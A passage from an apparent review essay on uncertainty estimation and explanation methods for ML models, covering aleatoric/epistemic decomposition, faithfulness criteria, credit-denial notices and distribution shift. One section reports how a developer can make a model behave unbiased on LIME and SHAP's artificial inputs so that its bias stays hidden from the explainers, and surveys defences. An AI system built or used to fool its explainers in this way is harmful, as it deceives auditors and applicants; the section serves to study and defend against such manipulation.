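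The collapse occurs when training covers many simulated problems in which the hidden fact varies. Most ensembles learn from a single dataset. Young analyses this case for linear models with more weights than records and finds that the members' disagreement depends on their random starting weights. Doubling the spread of those weights quadruples the variance between members, even though the bank's knowledge has not changed. Practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, and the paper does not measure how wrong they typically are.

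### Whether the two estimates differ in practice

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means they rank the pictures identically. Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. If the two estimates are nearly interchangeable, calling one epistemic gives a developer no reason to expect more data to lower it.

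A later benchmark by a group that includes Mucsányi had less negative results. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated artificial outcomes for the inputs of 13 real datasets, so that they knew the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

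The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had an average correlation of 0.42, with epistemic uncertainty defined as a variance. An ordinary ensemble of neural networks gave estimates with a correlation of 0.36, so it didn't exaggerate the link between the two uncertainties. For one method based on boosted trees, the correlation was 1.00. The tasks had numerical outcomes, for which a model can estimate the noise separately from the mean. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, both estimates came from the same class probabilities, which may be why they were harder to separate.

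However, the methods whose two estimates were least entangled were not the most accurate. For every method, the epistemic estimate matched the true spread of plausible answers better than it matched the model's expected excess error. When a model is too simple for its data, all the versions of it in an ensemble can make the same confident mistakes.

Researchers often test epistemic estimates by checking whether they are higher for unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (2026) cites three studies in which the aleatoric estimate detected unfamiliar inputs better than the epistemic one. But Wizgall and colleagues show that the test is unreliable. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimate to pick out red ones. The two methods that had come closest to the true epistemic uncertainty scored almost 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. When they selected red and white wines that were equally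 far from the training data, the same two methods scored 0.53 and 0.55, and an ensemble of networks scored highest, at 0.67.

### Estimates on shifted data

Early benchmarks found that uncertainty estimates often fail when the data change. Wizgall and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, in which methods that detected unfamiliar inputs well were poorly calibrated under shift. They also cite a 2023 study by Gustafsson and colleagues, in which models that predict numbers became badly overconfident on real shifts.

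The failure isn't universal. Mucsányi and colleagues increasingly corrupted ImageNet photographs until accuracy fell below 25%, and nearly all the uncertainty scores still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, the scores deteriorated along with the accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's training data may cover enough of the variety in natural images to prevent this. A bank's records are unlikely to cover so much of what could change. Concept drift also alters the relation between inputs and outcomes, which corrupting photographs doesn't do.

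For language models, a change in what users ask can have a similar effect. *Why Don't You Know?* and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) report that uncertainty measures do worse on ambiguous questions. A score that worked on clear test questions could therefore fail when users start asking vaguer ones. *An Isotropic Approach* cites Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found existing estimators close to random when the uncertainty came partly from real ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, measure and dataset it tried. The method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and these may not exist for a new kind of user.

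Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty measures on trivia, mathematics and programming. Two measures based on agreement among repeated answers did best overall, but how well each measure worked depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that a measure tested on one task will work on another.

A more direct check compares a model's probabilities with the true ones, which requires a simulated world. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses memos about simulated companies, for which the exact chance of default can be calculated. It does the same for paper submissions and for AI agents suspected of leaking information. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for submissions, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest for companies and agents. Dai and colleagues did not test the models after a change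 in the simulated world, so their results don't show whether accurate probabilities stay accurate after a shift.

### What the estimates are good enough for

Uncertainty scores work better when they only have to rank predictions. A common use is to let the model answer the cases it is most certain about and pass the rest to a person. Mucsányi and colleagues measured accuracy as a model declined more and more of its least certain cases, then averaged the results. All but one of the uncertainty methods scored above 0.91. For a model with their baseline accuracy of 78.5%, declining cases at random would score about 0.785, and a perfect ranking about 0.975. So an explanation of why a model declined a case is about a score that does track errors, even if nobody knows how much of that score is aleatoric.

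Conformal prediction can turn a score into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. As with Watson and colleagues' intervals for attributions, the guarantee holds only on average, and drift can break it. Coverage of 90% could mean 95% for eight-ninths of applicants and 50% for the rest. A useless score can also reach 90% with larger sets, so correct coverage does not show that the score is worth explaining.

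The epistemic score can also help a developer choose which record to label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the score was a poor estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would fall in the long run, but that choosing records by it produced better models than choosing by total uncertainty. They suggest that the score is better at measuring how much the model will learn from the next record.

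*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide which explanation of a prediction to show. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the explanation because the model has learned too little about such cases. Otherwise, it shows a counterfactual when aleatoric uncertainty is high and a feature attribution when it is low. In the paper's tests, attributions were more stable when aleatoric uncertainty was low, which supports part of the rule. But if an ensemble's members had wrongly converged, its estimated epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero, and the system would show an explanation it should have withheld.

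Supporters can also argue that explaining an uncertainty score can reveal that the score is unsound. If an explanation attributes high epistemic uncertainty to an applicant's salary, but the bank has thousands of records with similar salaries, a developer has good reason to distrust the score. This check works only when the score is high enough for someone to ask for an explanation.

### Testing the label by adding data

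A bank can test an epistemic label by adding data and seeing whether the model improves. The model's own uncertainty score is a poor measure of improvement, because the predictions of an ensemble's members can converge without becoming more accurate, and Young notes that the formula for at least one widely used estimator makes the uncertainty shrink as data are added. Log loss on records held back from training is a better measure. For each record, it is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, it equals the true entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, and more data can reduce only the penalty.

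Suppose the model gives gig workers a 50% chance of repaying and divides the uncertainty into 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Its log loss on them is 1 bit. The bank trains one new version with 1,000 more of its usual records and another with 1,000 records of gig workers, then tests both on other gig workers:

| Loss after adding usual records | Loss after adding gig workers | Likely meaning |
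|---|---|---|
| Falls towards 0.47 | Falls towards 0.47 | The label was right, and the usual data are enough |
| Stays near 1 | Falls towards 0.47 | The label was right, but the bank needs different data |
| Stays near 1 | Stays near 1 | The label was wrong, or the model can't learn the pattern |

With 100 gig workers in the test set, the standard error would be about 0.1 bits, small enough to detect a fall of 0.53 bits but not one of 0.05. The bank should run the same test on a group whose uncertainty the model labels aleatoric, where the loss should stay about the same.

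A fall in the loss is stronger evidence than no change because, as Young points out, uncertainty that falls very slowly looks the same as uncertainty that never falls. If the loss doesn't change, the bank can try a more flexible model or add a new input, such as how regularly the person gets paid. An improvement from the new input would mean that some of the apparent noise came from missing information.

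The test is also expensive, since the bank has to lend to gig workers to learn whether they repay. A cheaper version is to train the model on a tenth of the existing records, then half, then all of them, and check whether its loss on the flagged group is still falling. This can show whether more data of the same kind would help, but not whether different data would.

Examples in a language model's prompt can take the place of new training data. When Dai and colleagues gave a model called Jev more labelled memos, its probabilities moved closer to the true probabilities for companies and paper submissions but hardly changed for suspected leaks. They could measure this directly because they knew the true probabilities. A bank observes only whether each borrower repays, so it can test the label for a group of similar applicants but never for one person.

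## Whether the explanations match what the model does

Suppose an attribution assigns most of a loan model's uncertainty about an applicant to her credit history and savings. An analyst can test this by replacing those two entries with typical values and running the model again. If the uncertainty hardly changes, the attribution was wrong about the model. Most tests of faithfulness work this way, and they check only the model's input-output behaviour, not its internal computation. Researchers developed these tests for explanations of predictions and later applied them to uncertainty.

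### Three criteria with three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three versions of the test. The first, infidelity, checks the size of the attributions:

Infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here s(x) is the model's score for the input x, and I is a random change the analyst makes to that input. The term φ·I is the change in score that the attributions predict, which is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. Lower values of the measure are better.

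The other two criteria use only R, the set of features that the explanation names as most important:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(the features in R alone)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(all the features except R)

Sufficiency should be low, because the score should change little when only the named features are kept. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should drop when those features are removed.

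Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Keeping only features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 13, to 7, and keeping only 3 and 4 lowers it by 14, to 6. A smaller drop is better for sufficiency, so the explanation that names 2 and 3 does better on that test. Removing 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, to 5, and removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, to 1. A larger drop is better for comprehensiveness, so the explanation that names 3 and 4 does better there.

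Adding a third explanation gives each criterion a different winner:

| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution in the first row equals the drop in the score when that feature alone is missing, so the explanation's infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. A list of four numbers cannot describe the score for every combination of features. For example, feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are present, but the score is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are present.

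Shanklin and colleagues argue that each criterion defines a different quantity, so better measurement would not make the criteria agree. In their view, "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation that names two features doesn't specify whether they are necessary to the model or sufficient on their own, so the analyst has to decide which claim to test based on how the explanation will be used. A bank that wants a shorter application form needs features that suffice without the others, whereas a loan officer who wants to know which entries to double-check needs the features whose removal changes the model's output.

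This lets developers pick whichever criterion makes their method look best. Shanklin and colleagues want developers to report the criterion and their reasons for choosing it, so that others can challenge both.

### Stating the reasons for refusing a loan

In the US, a lender that refuses a credit application must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still applies.

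In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and divides the difference in score among the factors. The denial notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split those 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the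 lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. The law doesn't settle which method to use, because a lender's notice must give the reasons but not how much each contributed. The law's purposes include helping applicants fix errors and improve their applications, which favours naming the changes that would help most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values must justify them in terms of that purpose.

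The law gives more guidance on the reference profile. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a stronger profile, at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor, although the procedure allows others. With such a profile, a notice could list an applicant's savings as a reason for denial even if people with the same savings regularly get loans.

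### Tests on uncertainty attributions

Removing features is a less natural test of an explanation when the output is an uncertainty, because a model usually becomes less sure when it loses information. The value that replaces a removed feature may also create an unusual input on which the members of an ensemble disagree, so removing the real source of uncertainty can introduce a new one.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty attributions on eight measures, including feature removal. They used the diagonal method of Bley and colleagues, which measures how much each feature's attribution varies across an ensemble. They created their ensembles from a single network by randomly switching off neurons (Monte Carlo dropout) or connections (dropconnect) on each run.

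Three of the attribution methods work directly on the network: LRP, integrated gradients, and the slope for each feature multiplied by its value. The other two rely on random sampling. SHAP is a widely used family of programs that approximate Shapley values, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. These are some of the results with dropout for a network that predicts the quality of a wine from 11 chemical measurements:

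| Measure | LRP | Integrated gradients | Slope × value | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of rankings on repeat runs (1 = identical) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Cosine similarity on repeat runs (1 = identical proportions) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Feature removal (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Change in rank of an altered feature (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

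SHAP and LIME ranked the features almost at random. Someone who ran SHAP twice on the same wine would get two unrelated lists of reasons for the uncertainty. Cosine similarity doesn't show this, because it compares the attributions as a whole and ignores small differences between them. Both methods gave every feature nearly the same attribution, so tiny random differences probably decided the order. On a measure of how evenly the attribution is spread, which has a maximum of 2.40 for 11 features, SHAP scored 2.38 and LIME 2.36.

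The likely cause is that the variance of sampled attributions includes the explainer's sampling error as well as the disagreement between networks. Schiller and colleagues expected this, since the theory behind the diagonal method doesn't cover explainers that sample at random. They included SHAP and LIME to see whether the measures would detect the problem. The result is a strong reason not to combine these explainers with the diagonal method, but it isn't evidence against computing Shapley values directly from an entropy, as Watson and colleagues do.

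Sampling error is usually less severe when the explainers are applied to predictions. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran the explainers repeatedly on the same inputs and scored how much the rankings disagreed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). On a diabetes dataset with eight features, LIME scored 0.160 and a version of SHAP scored 0.058. On artificial data with 100 features, LIME scored 0.569. LIME's rankings were almost perfectly repeatable for about 69% of the diabetes cases but only 28% of the artificial ones, and they varied more when the model was more complex. Running the explainer several times on the same applicant is an easy way to check its repeatability before anyone acts on the result.

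In the feature-removal test, the near-random rankings in the table scored only 8% to 9% worse than the repeatable ones, so a good score is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The measure of how smoothly attributions change with the input was an even worse test. It gave SHAP the best score of all, perhaps because attributions that are always nearly even have little room to change.

The last row of the table tests a property that Schiller and colleagues call conveyance, which is whether added uncertainty reaches the attributions. They moved one measurement far outside its usual range and calculated

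Change in rank = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

On the wine data, the altered feature rose towards the top for the three methods that don't sample. The researchers repeated the test on MNIST digits by inverting the colours of 25 random patches in each picture. The average was negative for every method, from −0.144 to −0.440, so they concluded that the altered patches had become less important.

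That conclusion is too strong, because the formula penalises a fall more than it rewards a rise. A patch that drops from 10th to 20th scores −1, while one that climbs from 20th to 10th scores 0.5. If two patches swapped these places, their average would be −0.25. The negative averages therefore don't show that most patches fell, though they provide no evidence that the methods detected the change either. Schiller and colleagues also suspect that inverting colours was a poor choice of alteration.

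A second measure of conveyance compares the attributions with an approximate formula for how the random switching affects them. Across individual inputs, its correlation with the change-in-rank measure was close to zero on both datasets, and between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the two measures capture different aspects of conveyance, but one of them may not measure it at all. Both ranked SHAP and LIME last on the wine data, so a developer could use them to reject a method. Because their scores for individual explanations differ, a user couldn't rely on them to decide whether to trust the explanation of a particular prediction.

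These small experiments cover two simple datasets, with 100 test inputs in each of five rounds, and the wine network has only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Schiller and colleagues present the results as illustrations. The experiments show that the measures can conflict, but not which method would work best on a bank's model with hundreds of inputs.

### Explanations that don't depend on the model

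Saliency maps are attributions that highlight the important parts of an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods for producing them behave much like an edge detector, whose output can look like an explanation even though it outlines objects without using any model. The paper proposed two tests. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. An explanation that stays the same in either test can't be describing what the original network learned.

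Plain slopes passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses slopes in a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same after the researchers randomised every layer. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was lost, which people looking at the pictures could easily miss.

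An uncertainty map that highlights a digit's strokes is weak evidence that the method works. With a blank baseline, integrated gradients multiply the average slope at each pixel by the pixel's brightness, so the empty background gets zero from any network. The variance of those zeros is also zero, so the diagonal method would highlight only the strokes even if every member of the ensemble were untrained. Variances also have no sign, and sign was the clue that distinguished trained from random networks in the bird example.

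Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method may fail the tests because of the images used. If a picture contains only a digit, even a random network's map may highlight the digit, which is the right answer. They designed tasks in which the right answer would differ from the random network's map. In one, each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the correct object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They examined only two methods and judged the maps mainly by eye, but their example shows that failing the test on simple pictures isn't enough to rule out a method.

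They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but argue that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overstates the result of a test for this dependence. It reports that its maps changed when the weights were randomised and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which can also be true of a wrong map.

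The weight test would be easy to run on uncertainty attributions by comparing those from a trained ensemble with those from an untrained one. Schiller and colleagues did not include it among the eight measures they used.

### Questions an attribution can't answer

People often read a positive attribution as meaning that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero as meaning that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for methods with two properties:

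- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. Finally, it assumes that the model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, to combine any behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function (one made of straight segments) outside it.

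Under these conditions, no rule that looks only at the attribution can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. In the worst case

Sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports its absence. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the entropy of a prediction is 0.9 bits at an applicant's income and averages 0.5 bits over the baseline. Completeness fixes the attribution at the difference, 0.4 bits. A slightly higher income could raise the entropy in one model and lower it in another. Both models can still have an entropy of 0.9 bits at her income and an average of 0.5 bits, because adjusting the entropy at other incomes changes the average without changing the slope near hers. The attribution is therefore the same in both models,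 so it doesn't show whether a higher income would make the prediction more certain. The general proof uses models that respond to only one of their features, and linearity reduces these to the one-input case.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to contrived models. For a very simple family of random curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

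Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable for linear models, and slopes are reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, the analyst can test the model directly. For example, they can enter 20 different lengths of credit history and see whether a longer one lowers the entropy. This takes less computation than most Shapley estimates and answers the question exactly, at least for changes to one feature.

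The theorem also doesn't show that the attributions fail at what they were designed to do, which is to divide the difference between this input and the baseline. It is a mistake, though, to treat that division as a forecast of what would happen if a feature changed. The same caution applies when the output being explained is the variance estimate of Iversen and colleagues. The theorem doesn't cover the diagonal method, because that method isn't complete, but this is no evidence that the method would do better.

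### Models that deceive their explainers

Explainers that sample at random run the model on artificial inputs, and a developer can exploit this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can hide a model's bias from both explainers by making it give unbiased predictions on those inputs. The danger is greatest when the organisation supplying the explanation has a motive to mislead. A lender that discriminates could use such a model to produce adverse action notices with harmless-looking reasons, which would defeat one purpose of the law.

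*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a defence that detects when a model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones and then corrects the explanation. It worked on several real datasets and protected SHAP more easily than LIME, because SHAP's artificial inputs are more realistic. But the paper cites evidence that occasional manipulation is hard to detect. Researchers are still proposing defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

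These studies concern predictions, but an explainer that averages a model's entropy over artificial inputs has the same weakness. A developer could give the model the same entropy on every artificial input and so hide which feature makes its predictions about real people uncertain.

### Explanations where the model is least sure

Antorán and colleagues argued that explaining a prediction is of little use when the model is unsure of it. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, provide evidence for this. They added a little noise to inputs and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in the same order. The rankings were more stable for predictions with low epistemic uncertainty than for those with high. For random forests, discarding the more uncertain half of the inputs raised the average agreement from 0.821 to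 0.937 on the bean data and from 0.879 to 0.965 on the rice data, but only from 0.740 to 0.777 on the wine data. For a neural network explained with LIME, agreement on the wine data fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

Mikriukov and colleagues also report strong negative correlations between stability and uncertainty as they increased the noise. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups of inputs, because more noise would make the explanations less stable and the model less certain even if stability and uncertainty were otherwise unrelated.

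They argue that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful as well as less stable. When they replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, the output changed much less for uncertain inputs than for certain ones. But they measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. A prediction of 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and one of 55% has log-odds of 0.2, so bringing both down to 50% would change the first far more. The difference they found may therefore reflect the predictions' starting points rather than the faithfulness of the explanations. Replacing randomly chosen features as a comparison would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment doesn't include this.

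In another experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues added features that contained only random numbers, up to ten for every real one, and retrained the models. When epistemic uncertainty was high, SHAP assigned more of the importance to the random features. They take this as a sign of poor explanations, but the explanations could equally be accurate, since a model with few relevant records may have learned to rely on accidental patterns in the random numbers. The finding is a good reason not to treat such an attribution as a fact about beans or borrowers, but it doesn't show that the attribution misrepresents the model.

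Mikriukov and colleagues' advice to withhold these explanations or use more computation on them is sensible under either reading. It doesn't transfer directly to explanations of the uncertainty itself, because people need those most when uncertainty is high. The diagonal method even depends on attributions differing between ensemble members, but nobody has shown that its results are stable when the members disagree most.

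### Explanations after a model update

Drift leads developers to retrain their models, and explanations from the old model may not fit the new one. Ozechi (2026) tested this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using a public dataset of online payments, some fraudulent. The fraud detector was an isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The distributions of most inputs shifted over time, but Ozechi found no evidence of concept drift.

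Ozechi explained later transactions with the original model and with models that had been trained on newer data as well. The test replaced the five features that each explanation ranked highest with typical values, then measured how much the new model's score changed:

| Source of the five features | Average change in the new model's score |
|---|---|
| The new model's explanation | 3.6% to 4.1% |
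| The old model's explanation | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| Random choice | 0.2% |

The old explanations were far better than chance but had only 72% to 77% of the effect of the fresh ones. The gap didn't widen over the four periods, possibly because each new model's training data included all of the old model's, which would keep the two similar. Replacing the detector with a different kind of model could produce a larger gap.

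Ozechi also concludes that a model's explanations become less faithful to the model as the data drift. For the original model, replacing the top five features had 9.1% less effect in the last period than in the first. But the effect also fell by 5.6% for a model trained only on the last period, which should have fit that period best. Replacing features may therefore have less effect on the later transactions regardless of when the model was trained.

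This study, by a single author, tested one explanation method on one dataset and one detector, which was weak from the start. The top five features also received only 17% to 18% of the original model's total attribution, so a short list of reasons would have left out most of the explanation even before the update. Still, generating a new explanation takes little effort, and staff who have to justify a decision by the new model should do so. The old explanation remains a record of the decision it was made for.

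## Whether the cause of a drift can be found from the data

Poor sleep and depression often occur together, and each can cause the other. Imagine a clinic that records both for every patient and compares two years:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who sleep badly | 50% | 80% |
| Depression among bad sleepers | 80% | 80% |
| Depression among good sleepers | 20% | 20% |
| Patients with depression | 50% | 68% |
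| Bad sleep among patients with depression | 80% | 94% |
| Bad sleep among patients without it | 20% | 50% |

If poor sleep causes depression, one mechanism has changed. More patients sleep badly, but bad sleep affects their mood as it did before. If depression causes poor sleep, two mechanisms have changed. Depression has become more common, and patients now sleep worse whether or not they are depressed. Both explanations fit every number in the table, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

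The causal method of Budhathoki and colleagues, which swaps old and new mechanisms, attributes the whole 18-point rise in depression to sleep if the graph's arrow runs from sleep to depression, and none of it if the arrow is reversed. The account with only one change is simpler but not necessarily right, because two things can change in the same year. Treating the sleep problems of a random half of the patients and checking whether their depression improves would give much better evidence.

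Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that analysts generally can't learn the direction of causation from observational data, so their method for explaining a loss of accuracy needs the graph as an input. They illustrate this with a model that predicts Y as φX. In one version Y causes X, and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other X causes Y, and the average of X moves by the same amount. The model's average squared error changes equally in both:

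Change in error = (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

With φ = 0.5 and an average that moves from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1 in both versions. This example is less troubling than the clinic's because anyone with the records, and not just the error, could tell the versions apart. X has twice the variance of Y in one version and half in the other.

### What missing labels hide

The clinic may have to explain a drift before it has any diagnoses. Say its new patients have filled in a questionnaire about sleep, and the share who sleep badly has risen from 50% to 62%. If this is covariate shift, bad sleepers still have an 80% chance of depression and good sleepers a 20% chance, so the share of patients with depression is

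0.62 × 80% + 0.38 × 20% = 57.2%

If it is label shift, 80% of patients with depression still sleep badly, as do 20% of those without it. The share with depression, q, then has to satisfy

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62

which gives 70%. If the relation between sleep and depression may have changed in any way at all, every figure from 0% to 100% fits the questionnaires.

A model fitted to last year's records gives bad sleepers an 80% chance of depression and good sleepers a 20% chance. Under covariate shift, both figures are still correct. Under label shift, the true chances are 90% and 37% respectively, so the clinic would need to recalibrate the model.

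*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. Each assumption leads to a different way of reweighting the old records. Under covariate shift, the clinic would count each bad sleeper 1.24 times and each good sleeper 0.76 times, to match the new questionnaires. Under label shift, it would count each patient with depression 1.4 times and each of the others 0.6 times. An estimation method receives the same inputs in both cases, so one that is right under one assumption goes wrong under the other. The size of the mistake depends on the model. A model that diagnosed depression in everybody would be right 57.2% of the time under covariate shift and 70% under label shift, while one that diagnosed it only in bad sleepers would be right 80% of the time under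 both.

Collecting more questionnaires doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies sets of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate for every class. Its proof constructs two worlds with the same labelled old data and the same new inputs, but different outcomes for those inputs. Sets that reach the chosen rate in one world have to include answers that are unnecessary in the other. The paper lists covariate shift and label shift among the assumptions that make the problem solvable. Covariate shift also requires the new inputs to stay within the range of the old ones, and label shift requires that every class still occurs.

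Real drift may not be purely one kind or the other. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised assuming either kind alone as insufficient for common tasks, and analyses drift in which one kind follows the other. Mixed shifts can still have a unique solution. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves this when the outcome and some features shift together and the remaining features depend on them as before. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves it when the inputs typical of each outcome also change, but only in a restricted way common to all outcomes.

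Both proofs require linear independence, which roughly means that the input pattern for one outcome can't be a mixture of the patterns for other outcomes. If the sleep pattern of patients with a mixed diagnosis were an equal mixture of the patterns for anxiety and depression, a rise in the mixed diagnosis would look the same in the sleep data as equal rises in the other two.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption about the drift but can't confirm it. Under pure label shift, the clinic's share of bad sleepers would stay between 20% and 80%. A rise to 90% would therefore rule out pure label shift, but a share of 62% is compatible with both kinds of drift. A few labels are far more useful. Diagnosing 100 randomly chosen new patients would give an estimate of the share with depression with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish 57%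 from 70%.

A bank can't easily take such a sample, because it learns only whether the people it lends to repay. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives a formula that estimates the model's expected loss for each kind of applicant, corrects for the bank's selection, and averages the results over the new population. But the formula assumes covariate shift, so the bank can't use it to detect a change in how applicants' features relate to repayment.

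### Faults in the recorded data

Even complete labels can mislead if the inputs are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, or because the program that combines two tables fails to match some users to their listening records and enters a zero for them.

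Suppose 60% of inactive users leave, compared with 5% of active ones. If a fault records zero activity for 400 active users, alongside 100 who really are inactive, the share of users with a recorded zero who leave drops from 60% to 16%. An analyst with all the labels would see concept drift, although no listener's behavior had changed.

Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Reweighting the old records treats the drift as a change in the listeners. Optimal transport, as they use it, matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which treats the drift as a change in how the service records its listeners. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

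| What changed | Assuming the score is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording, through a failed match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When their assumption was wrong, both methods did worse than assuming that the drift had no effect. They also did worse when both causes were present, which is the case an engineer is least likely to recognise.

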